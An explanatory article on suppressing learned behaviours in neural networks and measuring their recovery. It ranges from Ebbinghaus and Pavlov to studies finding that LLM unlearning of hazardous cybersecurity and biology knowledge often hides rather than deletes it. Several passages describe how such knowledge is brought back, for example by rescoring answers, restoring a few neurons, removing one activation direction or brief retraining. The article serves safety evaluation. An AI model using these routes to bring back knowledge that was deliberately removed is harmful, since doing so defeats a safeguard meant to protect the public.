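# Suppression and recovery of learned behaviours in neural networks as evidence of internal structure

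## The experiment and the ideas it relies on

Neural networks sometimes stop showing a learned behaviour and then show it again after more training. Researchers cause this on purpose to find out what a network retains. They train a network until it shows some behaviour, intervene so that the behaviour becomes rare or absent (suppression), train the network further, and record whether the behaviour comes back (recovery). Developers who train a behaviour out of a model need to know whether the next round of training will restore it. Researchers also treat recovery as evidence about the network's internal structure. The strength of that evidence depends on how networks store and lose what they learn.

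### What training changes

A neural network is a calculation carried out by simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation. The activations in the first layer encode the input. Each later unit takes the activations of the units that feed it, multiplies each by the strength of the connection between them, called a weight, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The last layer gives the output. Activations change with every input, but weights change only during training, so anything the network retains from training must lie in its weights. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

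Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall short of the ones the trainer wanted. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is close to zero when that token had nearly all the probability and large when it had almost none. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, works out for each weight *w* how much the loss *E* would change if the weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

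new *w* = old *w* − ε × ∂*E*/∂*w*

The constant ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a network that has already been trained, usually with fewer and narrower examples.

Gradient descent only lowers the loss on the examples it receives. If a model that writes good French is fine-tuned for a month on English contracts, the loss has no term for preserving its French. That ability may fade, it may survive because training did not change the weights it depends on, or it may remain nearly intact while a small change elsewhere keeps the model from using it.

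The field separates a behaviour from the mechanism that produces it. A behaviour is a measurable regularity in a network's outputs, such as writing French or answering a set of factual questions correctly. The mechanism is whatever the weights and activations do to produce that regularity. It usually involves representations, which are patterns of internal activity that carry information later computation can use, and a readout, which is the part of the network that turns internal activity into output. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and damage to the readout alone can abolish a behaviour while leaving the earlier representations unchanged.

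### Train, suppress, train further

The following example and its numbers are invented. A researcher has a small language model that answers questions in plain prose and wants to train it to end every answer with a rhyming couplet. To measure this behaviour, the researcher asks the model 500 new questions and calculates the share of answers whose last two lines rhyme. The behaviour curve plots that share against training steps.

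In the first phase the researcher fine-tunes the model on questions with rhymed answers. The share of its answers that rhyme starts near zero, rises steeply once the model learns the pattern, and levels off at 95% after 1,000 steps. In the second phase she fine-tunes the same model on questions with plain answers. She could instead edit the weights directly or switch off some component, and each intervention leaves something different behind. With fine-tuning, the share of rhymed answers falls quickly and stays near zero. If she stopped here, she would report that the model no longer rhymed.

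She can run the third phase in two ways. Suppose she fine-tunes the model on twenty rhymed answers, and the curve returns to 90% within 60 steps. The model needed nearly 1,000 steps to get there the first time. Psychologists and machine learning researchers both call this reduction in training "savings". But the twenty answers themselves teach rhyming, so some of the climb would occur in any network trained on them. She therefore needs a never-trained control, a comparable network that never learned to rhyme and is fine-tuned on the same answers. Suppose instead that she fine-tunes the model on cookery recipes with no rhymes in them, and the curve rises to 30%. This recovery is smaller, but in one respect it is stronger evidence that the model kept its ability to rhyme, because nothing in the recipes rewarded rhyming.

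The flat stretch in the middle can hide large differences between models. A model that rhymes once in 5,000 answers and one that rhymes once in a billion will both most likely score zero on a test of 500 questions, but further training may bring the rhyming back at very different speeds.

### Three claims from one curve

Suppose the rhymes return. People draw up to three conclusions, and each one asks for more evidence than the last.

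The modest conclusion is that suppression hid the behaviour rather than deleting it. This holds only if something left over from the first phase makes the behaviour return faster or more broadly than it would emerge in a network that never learned to rhyme. Comparing the behaviour curve with a good control can show this and measure how much was left over, but not what form it takes.

A stronger conclusion is that the behaviour has a particular internal structure. Rhyming might depend on a single direction, a line in the space of activations along which the behaviour varies, with suppression reducing the activity along that line and further training increasing it again. Or the model might pick its rhyme word before it starts the final line. A curve of rhyme counts is consistent with both explanations, and with a third in which thousands of weights each changed slightly without any simple structure.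 To choose between them, a researcher has to examine the activations, change the proposed structure and see whether the rhymes appear and disappear with it. She also has to check that the same structure produces the rhymes before suppression and after recovery, since further training may have built another way to produce them.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the network is pursuing the behaviour, meaning that it selects its outputs because they lead to rhymes. AI safety researchers use the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that itself searches over options using an objective represented inside it. The curve hardly supports this conclusion, because gradient descent changes the weights in the third phase, and it would restore rhymes just as well in a network with no aims. Evidence of pursuit would have to come from the model's choices, for example if it found new ways to reach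 a rhyme when its usual ones were blocked.

### Where the method comes from

Hermann Ebbinghaus described how to measure savings in *Memory* (1885), long before artificial neural networks existed. A recall test shows only whether a person can recite a poem, so it doesn't distinguish someone who almost remembers it from someone who has never heard it. Ebbinghaus therefore had the person learn the poem again. A poem learned by heart and forgotten after half a year takes noticeably less time to relearn than it took to learn at first. It also takes less time than a similar new poem of the same length. This second comparison is equally important, because a person who had simply got better at learning poems would also relearn the old poem faster, but would learn the new one just as quickly. The new poem serves the same purpose as the never-trained control for the rhyming model.

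Ebbinghaus then measured this, with himself as the only subject. He learned lists of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited, and relearned them to the same standard. Relearning saved him 58% of the original work after about twenty minutes, about a third after a day, and about a fifth after a month. He did not think these figures settled what forgetting is. Psychologists of his day had three accounts of it: that old impressions survive unchanged beneath newer ones, that they sink into mere dispositions from which the mind can rebuild them, and that they crumble into parts. Savings of a third are compatible with all three, and he proposed to measure first and leave theory aside for a while. A researcher who sees a network recover a behaviour but cannot examine its internals is in much the same position.

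The idea that a response can disappear without being destroyed comes from research on animal learning. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at a signal by giving them food after it, then gave the signal without food until the response dwindled, a process he named extinction. Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, describes a demonstration he gave in a lecture. A metronome sounded for thirty seconds at a time, every two minutes, with no food, until the dog produced only 3 drops of saliva after a delay of 13 seconds. Twenty-three minutes later, with no training in between, the dog produced 6 drops after 5 seconds of the same sound. This return of a response with time alone is called spontaneous recovery.

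Pavlov argued from results like this one that extinction is a form of inhibition. If it had broken the nervous connections, the response could not have returned without fresh training. Fatigue could not explain it either, since the salivary glands went on working indefinitely as long as food followed the signal. He also found that further repetitions after the saliva had stopped deepened the extinction without any visible change. He called this "silent extinction beyond the zero" and measured it by how long the response took to return. Suppression may likewise deepen unseen along the flat stretch of the rhyme curve, and it can be measured in the same way. The analogy fails in one respect. A dog's brain keeps changing while the dog is idle, but an idle network's weights do not, so a network with fixed weights has no spontaneous recovery. The behaviour can return only if the network is trained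 further or tested on different inputs.

Seventy-five years later, Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviewed the evidence that had built up since and reached the same conclusion. In his account, extinction adds a second thing learned, which the animal keeps alongside the first, and the surroundings determine which of the two controls its response. Consistent with this, rabbits relearn an extinguished eye-blink response significantly faster than they learn one to a new signal. But Bouton also reports experiments on fear and taste aversion in which relearning after many extinction trials can be slower than the original learning. In some of the fear experiments, other tests showed that the original learning had survived. He attributes the slow relearning to the animal continuing to retrieve what it learned during extinction. This complicates the use of relearning curves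 to measure savings, because slow relearning is much weaker evidence that nothing remained than fast relearning is that something did.

The idea entered neural network research in the 1980s. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described how a network that had lost a set of associations could regain all of them after practice on only some. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, reproduced the effect in a simpler network and explained it. The network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units (units between input and output) and 10 output units, and it learned to link 100 random strings of ten binary digits to 100 other random strings. After 1,300 passes through the whole set, it made no errors. Hinton and Plaut then trained it for 400 passes on 5 new random pairs, without practice on the old ones, which degraded its recall of the originals. Finally,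 they retrained it on 50 of the original 100 pairs and tested the other 50. In the early passes, the pairs left out improved nearly as much as the retrained pairs, even when the retraining covered only 10 of the 100.

This is held-out recovery, the return of suppressed items that do not appear in the further training. Because the pairs were random, the rehearsed ones could not have taught the network the rest, so the information must have been in the weights already. According to Hinton and Plaut, the effect occurs because each association is spread over many connections, so rehearsing a few associations pushes all the weights back towards their old values.

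A network with two weights and one output shows why. For each association, the pairs of weights that give the right answer form a straight line on a plane, and a network that has learned two associations sits where the two lines cross. If its weights are moved a fixed distance from the crossing in a random direction, retraining on one association moves them straight towards its line. From more than half of the possible starting points, this also brings them closer to the other line. The only exception is when the lines are perpendicular, and then retraining on one association does not help the other. The distance the weights are moved does not affect this result.

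For random inputs made of zeros and ones, Hinton and Plaut calculate that a small step of retraining on one association should improve another by a quarter as much, on average. If a network is retrained on 50 of 100 associations, each rehearsed association gains 1 unit from its own practice and 49 × 0.25 from the others, for a total of 13.25. Each omitted association gains 50 × 0.25, or 12.5. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.94, which agreed well with their simulations of networks without hidden units. This benefit to the omitted associations shrinks as retraining goes on.

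The result is good evidence that the associations were hidden rather than deleted. It is not evidence of a neat internal structure, because the explanation depends on each association being spread across the whole network, and a table of random digits is not plausibly a goal of the network. The calculation also assumes that the damage moves the weights in a random direction. Deliberately suppressing a behaviour moves them in a direction chosen for its effect, so the quarter-strength transfer may not occur in that case.

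A more recent study, *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, applies the psychologists' design to neural networks and also examines the networks' internals. The researchers trained 40 recurrent networks (networks whose activations at one moment feed into the next) to move a simulated arm with six muscles. They then added a force that pushed the hand sideways, trained the networks until their reaches were nearly straight again, removed the force for 10,000 rounds of training, and finally brought it back. Just before the force returned, the sideways error was within 0.1 millimetres of its level before the force was first added, so the adaptation seemed to be gone, judged by behaviour alone. When the force returned, the first errors were smaller than they had been the first time, and the networks adapted faster. Earlier practice against a force in the opposite direction did not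 help and made the first errors larger, so general experience with forces does not explain the savings.

Learning to cope with the force left a trace in the networks' activations. It shifted their average activity just before each movement along one particular direction, and the long stretch without the force only partly undid this shift. When the researchers pushed the activity back along that direction, the networks' advantage on meeting the force again shrank or vanished. Pushing it further forward increased the advantage. These interventions provide evidence about internal structure that learning curves could not. However, the researchers measured their effect on errors when the force returned, before any retraining. The experiment therefore ties the direction to only one part of the savings, the smaller first errors, and leaves open what made the later relearning faster.

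## What different kinds of suppression leave inside the network

In the arm-control networks, ordinary training without the force hid the adaptation but left part of the shift in the networks' activity. Cutting connections, cancelling some of the activity or adjusting the last layer could have abolished the same behaviour, but each method would have left something different for later training to work with. A recovery curve is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the suppression worked, especially where it acted on the path from input to output and whether it changed the weights.

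Some interventions change the activations each time the network runs and leave the weights alone. When the researcher stops applying one, the behaviour returns immediately and in full, and she learns nothing new from its return. Others change the weights, so the original values remain only in a saved copy, and any recovery has to start from what the change left intact.

| Intervention | Where it acts | Changes weights? | What it can leave intact |
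|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted output threshold | Last layer | Yes, one number per output | Everything before the threshold |
| Direction projected out | Activations at a chosen layer | Only if built into the weights | Earlier layers, later weights that read the direction, information along other directions |
| Clamped feature | Activations at a chosen layer | No | Any activity that the feature does not describe |
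| Pruned neurons | Chosen units | Yes | Other neurons that contribute to the behaviour |
| Fine-tuning on narrower data | Anywhere the gradient reaches | Yes, possibly all | Anything the new examples do not push against |
| Unlearning objective | Depends on the loss | Yes, many | Any knowledge that need not change for the loss to fall |

### Thresholds, directions and neurons

The lightest of these interventions changes a single number, a unit's bias. Most units add this constant to their weighted sum before passing the result through the fixed curve. A common curve, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone, so the bias works as a threshold. If a researcher lowers the bias far enough, the unit outputs zero for every input, but its incoming weights are unchanged.

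Projection usually acts earlier. Suppose the activations of the rhyming model at some layer form a list of numbers *h*, and rhyming varies along a direction *d*, a list of the same length scaled so that *d*·*d* = 1. The dot product *d*·*h* measures how far *h* extends along *d*. Subtracting that part gives

*h′* = *h* − *d*(*d*·*h*)

*h′* has no component along *d*, because *d*·*h′* = *d*·*h* − (*d*·*d*)(*d*·*h*) = 0. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), then *h′* is (0, 4). The component of *h* at right angles to *d* is unchanged.

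The researcher can perform this subtraction every time the model runs, or she can build it into the weights. If a layer computes *h* = *Wx* from its input *x*, replacing the weight matrix *W* with

*W′* = *W* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*W*)

gives the same *h′* for every input. The two versions come apart when training resumes. While the subtraction runs, the part of *W* that writes along *d* has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves it where it was. The old values take effect again as soon as the subtraction stops. Editing the weights deletes those values, but nothing prevents gradient descent from rebuilding them, and the later layers that read activity along *d* are still in place. In both versions the earlier layers may go on working out what the model needs for a rhyme.

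Pruning removes units by fixing their output at zero, which works badly when many units share the job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on the alignment research blog of the AI company Anthropic, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, removal took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges. A test that scores only right and wrong would count this fact as gone. But Borges is also a famous Latin American writer, so a good deal of what the model had learned about the book was still shaping its output.

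Pruning can also remove more than the researcher intends. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, that raises the probability of the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Switching it off to weaken one fact also removes support for the other. The remaining neurons can sometimes compensate for the missing ones within the same run of the network, an effect called self-repair.

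Fine-tuning on narrower data gives the researcher little control over where the network changes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after fine-tuning on narrow domains and found strong biases in the activations, which revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even on the first few tokens of random text. So narrow training can add a bias that is present whatever the input, and this could stop a model rhyming while leaving the machinery for rhyming intact. However, the comparison does not show whether older behaviour survives, because it only examined what fine-tuning adds.

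Unlearning is training designed to remove particular knowledge and spare the rest. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes three ways of doing it. Gradient difference raises the loss on text about the unwanted subject and lowers it on other text:

loss = α × (loss on text to retain) − (loss on text to forget)

where α sets how much weight the retained text gets. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, disturbs the activations at some layers when the input concerns the unwanted subject and preserves them otherwise. Random incorrect answer takes multiple-choice questions and trains the model on each of the wrong choices, written out as plain text.

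None of these losses measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights. A model can reach a low gradient-difference loss by lowering the probability of the right words at the last layer. It can satisfy RMU by detecting the subject and scrambling what follows, and the wrong-answer method by learning new answers that outweigh the old one. Distinguishing these outcomes from deletion requires looking inside the network, which is easiest when the network is very small.

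### Two features on one axis

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network in which they could trace every contribution. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input is a list of 16 numbers, one for each feature. A feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. An encoder *E* reduces the 16 numbers to 4 hidden activations, and a decoder turns these into 16 outputs:

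*h* = *Ex*

*x̂* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*)

Here *U* holds the decoder's weights and *b* its biases, one for each output. Each feature adds its own direction, multiplied by the feature's strength, to the hidden activations. Sixteen directions cannot all be at right angles in four dimensions, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. Samanta and colleagues made two features, A and B, overlap completely by giving them opposite directions on one axis. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder.

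Features A and B together contribute *e*_B(*x*_B − *x*_A) to the hidden activations, where *e*_B is B's direction and *x*_A and *x*_B are the strengths of the two features. Because A and B point in opposite directions along the same axis, projecting out that axis removes both contributions. More generally, if the dot product of two features' unit directions is ρ, projecting out one leaves the other with a squared length of 1 − ρ². This is 1 when the directions are at right angles (ρ = 0), 0.75 at ρ = −0.5, and 0 at ρ = −1.

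A slanted projection can remove B and leave A unchanged, as long as the two directions do not lie on exactly the same line. However, it must amplify some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. This factor is about 7 when ρ is −0.99. At ρ = −1, no linear edit can remove B and leave A unchanged.

A bias can suppress B without suppressing A because it acts after the decoder has read their shared axis from one side. The sum at B's output unit is *qm* + *b* when only B is present, at strength *m*, and −*qm* + *b* when only A is present at that strength, with *q* positive. For example, if *q* = 1 and *b* = −0.1, B at strength 0.5 gives a sum of 0.4, which passes through the ReLU. If *b* falls to −1.5, the same input gives −1.0 and the output is zero, as it is for any strength up to 1. A's output unit is unaffected because it reads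 the axis from the opposite side and has its own bias.

Samanta and colleagues suppressed B by training the decoder for 5,000 steps with a penalty on the square of B's output, added to the usual reconstruction error, rather than by setting the bias by hand. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that B's output is higher for a randomly chosen input containing B than for one without it, counting ties as half. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 models with the opposed pair, AUROC fell from 0.853 before suppression to 0.504 after, because almost every output was now exactly zero and the inputs tied. The mean squared error on A stayed at 0.0203.

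Projecting out B's direction in the same models also reduced detection of B to chance, at 0.499, but it more than doubled the error on A, to 0.0457. LEACE, which removes whatever a linear predictor could use to detect B while distorting the activations as little as possible, gave nearly the same result, with detection of B at 0.502 and an error on A of 0.0440.

The researchers then restored only B's bias to its value before suppression. AUROC rose to 0.820, about nine tenths of the way back, but this overstates how well the recovered detector works. In a larger set of 100 models, restoring the bias raised AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815, but a threshold strict enough to allow about 1% false alarms caught only 35.5% of the inputs containing B. Some errors cannot be corrected when A and B occur together. A alone at strength 0.3 and A at 0.6 with B at 0.3 both leave −0.3 on the axis, so no readout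 of the hidden activations can distinguish them.

The recovery is also not evidence that training tends to preserve a hidden feature. The researchers held the encoder fixed, so B's representation could not have disappeared, and putting back B's output weights and bias together restores the original function exactly. The experiment is more useful for judging which signs of recovery to trust.

### False recovery and false silence

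Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU at B's output with an absolute value, which turned every negative sum into a positive output. B's output rose, and on inputs that contained B, the error fell from 0.397 to 0.229, almost as low as the 0.223 they got by restoring the bias. But AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing.

The illustrative numbers show why. With the lowered bias, B alone at strength 0.5 gives a sum of −1.0 and A alone at the same strength gives −2.0, so B's sum is correctly higher. Taking absolute values turns these into 1.0 and 2.0, so B's output unit now responds more strongly to A than to B. It also responds to an empty input, at 1.5 in the example and at 0.766 on average in the trained models. The patched unit ranked A alone above B alone in all 100 models. Tests using only inputs that contained B would have shown a recovery nearly as good as the real one.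 The same mistake is possible with the rhyming model if further training makes it end every answer in a rhyme, including those that never rhymed before suppression.

A network can also keep its ability to detect B when suppression makes its output very small. In 30 further models the researchers replaced the ReLU with GELU, a smoother curve that shrinks negative sums without cutting them off at exactly zero. Suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC only fell from 0.853 to 0.851, because it depends on the order of the outputs, which suppression had largely preserved. Restoring the bias raised the typical output size to 0.039 and left AUROC at 0.851. Judged by output size, the network had lost B and partly recovered it, but its ability to tell inputs with B from inputs without it had barely changed.

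Even the ReLU networks could have suppressed B by shrinking its output. For a given input, the penalised loss is lowest when B's output is one seventeenth of B's true strength, and shrinking the output by a constant factor leaves AUROC at 0.853. Training instead pushed the sums below the threshold. The same objective can therefore leave detection intact or hide it completely, depending on the path training takes.

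### When the representation can change too

Fine-tuning normally changes every layer, so Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression with a trainable encoder. When the encoder learned at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer recovered B, with an AUROC of 0.501, about chance. The AUROC of a linear probe, trained separately to predict B from a weighted sum of the hidden activations, fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

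Training the other outputs on inputs containing B caused most of the shrinkage in B's direction, and the penalty on B's output had a much smaller effect. The researchers took the 30 models in which only the readout had changed, unfroze the encoder, and trained three copies of each for another 5,000 steps. When they trained only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output, the length of B's direction shrank to 0.0025. When they did the same with B absent from every input, it stayed at exactly 0.2. When they trained only B's output, including the penalty, it shrank slightly, to 0.1756.

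B's presence says nothing about the other features, so in a crowded hidden layer its activity is noise for the outputs that training is trying to improve. Samanta and colleagues derive the cost under simplified assumptions. If *v* is B's contribution to the hidden activations, the loss on the other outputs is

*L*(*v*) = *L*(0) + (σ²/*n*) *v*ᵀ*Hv*

where σ² is the variance of B's strength, *n* is the number of features and *H* records how strongly the other outputs pick up activity in each direction. Any part of *v* that disturbs the other outputs raises the loss, and gradient descent shrinks it. A part that they do not pick up costs nothing and stays. This bears on the design of recovery experiments. If the researcher with the rhyming model fine-tunes it on recipes and sees no rhymes return, the recipes themselves may have worn away a representation that the original suppression had spared.

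Some trace of B still remained. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, detected B with an AUROC of 0.722 after the encoder had adapted, compared with 0.931 before. Adding noise amounting to 10% of the original size of the hidden activations reduced this to 0.502. Whether such a trace counts as a retained representation is partly a matter of definition. A strong enough predictor can recover the information from clean inputs, but nothing suggests that the network's own readout could use it.

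The figure of 0.820 comes from a favourable case. With an extra trainable layer between encoder and output, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with the original 0.787. In 30 models that learned their own encoders, suppressing the readout lowered AUROC from 0.795 to 0.540, and it then recovered to 0.658. Opposed pairs also arise without the researchers imposing them. They appeared in 13 of 240 training runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when the inputs were arranged so that A and B rarely occurred together. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that large language models follow the same dynamics.

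### Clamping a feature

Nobody knows in advance what the features of a language model are. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite the model's activations at some layer as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Often a feature turns out to correspond to something recognisable, such as text about biology. A researcher can then clamp it, which means holding its value at zero or some other constant while the model runs. The rewriting is never perfect, so she normally adds back the reconstruction residual, the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to capture. If *z* is the list of feature values for the activations *h* and *D* turns such a list back into activations, the clamped model uses

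*h′* = *D*(clamped *z*) + (*h* − *D*(*z*))

Everything in the second bracket passes through the clamp untouched.

Clamping biology features to zero was ineffective in two small versions of Google's Gemma model, according to work published by the research training programme MATS. The researchers had to clamp the features to negative values to stop the model from answering some of the questions correctly. Clamping several features this way at once suppressed several topics, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU.

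A clamp that suppresses a behaviour may still block only one of the routes to it. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, distinguish a causal handle from a complete bottleneck. A set of features is a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour, and a complete bottleneck only if no permitted change elsewhere in the activations can restore the behaviour while the clamp stays on. They tested for a bottleneck by searching for small additions to the activations that would restore the original behaviour.

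In one test, Cui and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from a benchmark of hazardous biology knowledge. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four choices, and found 91 cases in which the clamp turned a right answer into a wrong one. The search restored all 91 right answers, but it was free to move the clamped features, which drifted some way from their set values, so part of the recovery may have come from undoing the clamp. When they confined the search to changes that avoided the clamped features, it restored 90 of the 91 with no measurable drift. In a simpler test, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the search restored all 37 answers that the clamp had reversed.

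These results rule out a complete bottleneck, at least for the clamped features. They also suggest that other routes run through the reconstruction residual, which the clamp leaves unchanged by design. In an experiment on refusals, Cui and colleagues traced the restored behaviour mainly to this residual.

The results are weaker evidence about what the model knows. In the biology test, the search was aimed at the correct option, and an optimiser with access to the activations might have been able to steer the model to a wrong option just as easily. Aiming the same search at wrong options, or running it on a model that never knew the answers, would help show whether the search restored knowledge or supplied the answer. A complete bottleneck is also a demanding standard, because a large enough change to the activity near the end of a network can produce almost any output. Whether a network meets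 the standard therefore depends on how large a change is permitted.

### Twenty-three unlearned models

Unlearning objectives change many weights at once, without anyone choosing which ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, comparing them neuron by neuron with their originals. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The usual test for such knowledge is a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions in which the model picks a letter from A to D. Some of the models scored close to 25%, which is what guessing would give.

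Shone and Dunlap also scored the questions without the letters, by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the text of each answer. The news site Infobae reports that in 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. Both tests used the same weights and differed only in the way of asking. A Microsoft Research study described in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) found a similar gap when the researchers altered their questions and used strategic prompts. They recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), though the typical rate may be lower.

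Comparing neurons revealed two ways the knowledge was hidden. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but still fired weakly on other text. Infobae describes this as noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare it to a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input.

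With gradient ascent and three related methods, by contrast, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. 凤凰网 reports that these methods raised the activity of neurons that fire on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. The damage therefore spread to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

Interventions support this account. In some models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour was enough to bring suppressed answers back to first place. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This control ties the suppression to particular neurons. Without it, the recovery might have been explained by a general return towards the original model.

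Backdoor-like methods may succeed on the standard test because of how it is scored. The training text for unlearning does not contain every fact in the 1,987 questions, so a method that deleted exactly the facts it was trained on would leave the others in place and score poorly. To lower the score on all of the questions, a method has to respond to something they have in common, most obviously their subject. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap doubt whether a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge missing from the list of things to remove, and propose separating such knowledge from the rest during the original training.

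The count of 14 probably understates how much the models retained. For two of the unlearning methods, 凤凰网 reports that the right answer ranked first on between 32% and 47% of questions. A model in that range falls short of "most" and would seem to have forgotten. The share rose to between 72% and 84% when Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction, along which unlearning had shifted the activity on cybersecurity questions. The same arithmetic is used to suppress a behaviour, but here it removed the suppression. Ranking the right answer first only requires choosing among four supplied sentences, and the study did not test whether any of these models could help a person carry out an attack.

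## How recovery is measured and which controls it needs

Some of the unlearned cybersecurity models seemed to have forgotten nearly everything when they had to answer with a letter, but rather little when the test ranked whole answers. Recovery experiments have the same problem and a further one, because the researcher has to score the network at least three times (before suppression, after it and after further training) and combine the scores into a single figure. Four ways of calculating this figure are in common use, and they can give conflicting results for the same network.

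### Four measures

The recovery fraction is the share of the lost behaviour that comes back:

recovery fraction = (after further training − suppressed) / (original − suppressed)

Suppose 95% of the rhyming model's answers rhyme at first, 1% rhyme after suppression and 30% rhyme after fine-tuning on recipes. The recovery fraction is (30 − 1)/(95 − 1), or about 0.31. It is negative if further training suppresses the behaviour more, and it exceeds 1 if the behaviour ends up stronger than it was at first. If suppression barely worked, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the scores change the result a lot.

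If the chance of rhyming rises from one in a billion to one in 5,000, the recovery fraction is almost zero, so some researchers use log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the behaviour. Log-odds are 0 when *p* is 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. On this scale, the chance of rhyming rises from −20.7 to −8.5.

Steps to a threshold is the number of training updates a network needs before its score first reaches a level the researcher chose in advance. Researchers usually have to interpolate this number because they test the network only at intervals. If the threshold is 90%, and 85% of answers rhyme after 40 steps and 92% after 60, a straight line between the two points crosses the threshold at 40 + 20 × 5/7, or about step 54. Dropping runs that never reach the threshold makes relearning look faster than it is, so researchers should count them as taking longer than the training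 lasted.

Savings compare two of these counts:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps to learn without the earlier training)

If the rhyming model took about 950 steps to reach 90% the first time and 54 to reach it again, its savings are 1 − 54/950, or 94%. But the two counts are not strictly comparable, because the model first learned from a large set of rhymed answers and relearned from only twenty. A fairer denominator is the number of steps a never-trained control needs to reach 90% on the same twenty answers. If the control needs 180 steps, the savings drop to 1 − 54/180, or 70%.

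Held-out recovery requires a behaviour that divides into separate items. Suppose a network learns 100 invented facts perfectly, suppression leaves it with 4% of them, and the researcher retrains it on 50. If it then answers 64% of the other 50 correctly, its held-out recovery fraction is (64 − 4)/(100 − 4), or 0.63. Hinton and Plaut used this design with random strings, and Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger later applied it to unlearned language models. The design works only if no fact can be inferred from the others. Rhyming does not divide into such items, because practice on any couplet teaches the network to write others.

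The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of unlearning methods. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied a dozen such methods to several language models, then gave most of the resulting models the same brief training on text from the forgotten subjects. The table shows five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, scored on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 0.25. The original model scored 0.698 on these questions and 0.657 on questions about other subjects.

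| Unlearning method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | Gain | Recovery fraction | Other subjects, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 0.269 | 0.687 | 0.418 | 0.97 | 0.614, 0.646 |
| RMU | 0.329 | 0.694 | 0.365 | 0.99 | 0.647, 0.646 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.057 | 1.00 | 0.641, 0.657 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0 | 0 | 0.268, 0.287 |
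| Align-then-unlearn | 0.698 | 0.705 | 0.007 | undefined | 0.657, 0.665 |

Ataee and Triantafillou report the gain. By that measure, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer other answers to the unwanted ones, looks seven times as resistant to relearning as Adaptive RMU. The recovery fraction shows that both models regained nearly everything they had lost, so direct preference optimisation had a smaller gain because it had removed less. Align-then-unlearn removed nothing, so it has no recovery to measure. Gradient ascent looks perfectly resistant by either measure, but the last column shows that the model could barely answer questions about anything.

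### Results that only look like recovery

Sometimes a suppressed behaviour is still available before any further training. If rephrasing a question brings back the suppressed answer, then further training that also brings it back shows little. Researchers can check for this by first trying methods that need no training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested four on the language model Yi-6B after gradient-ascent unlearning: rounding the weights to a lower precision, paraphrasing the questions, putting a fixed prefix in front of them, and including five of the forgotten examples in the prompt. None of these restored the forgotten knowledge. If training then restores it, the cause is probably the changes that training made to the weights.

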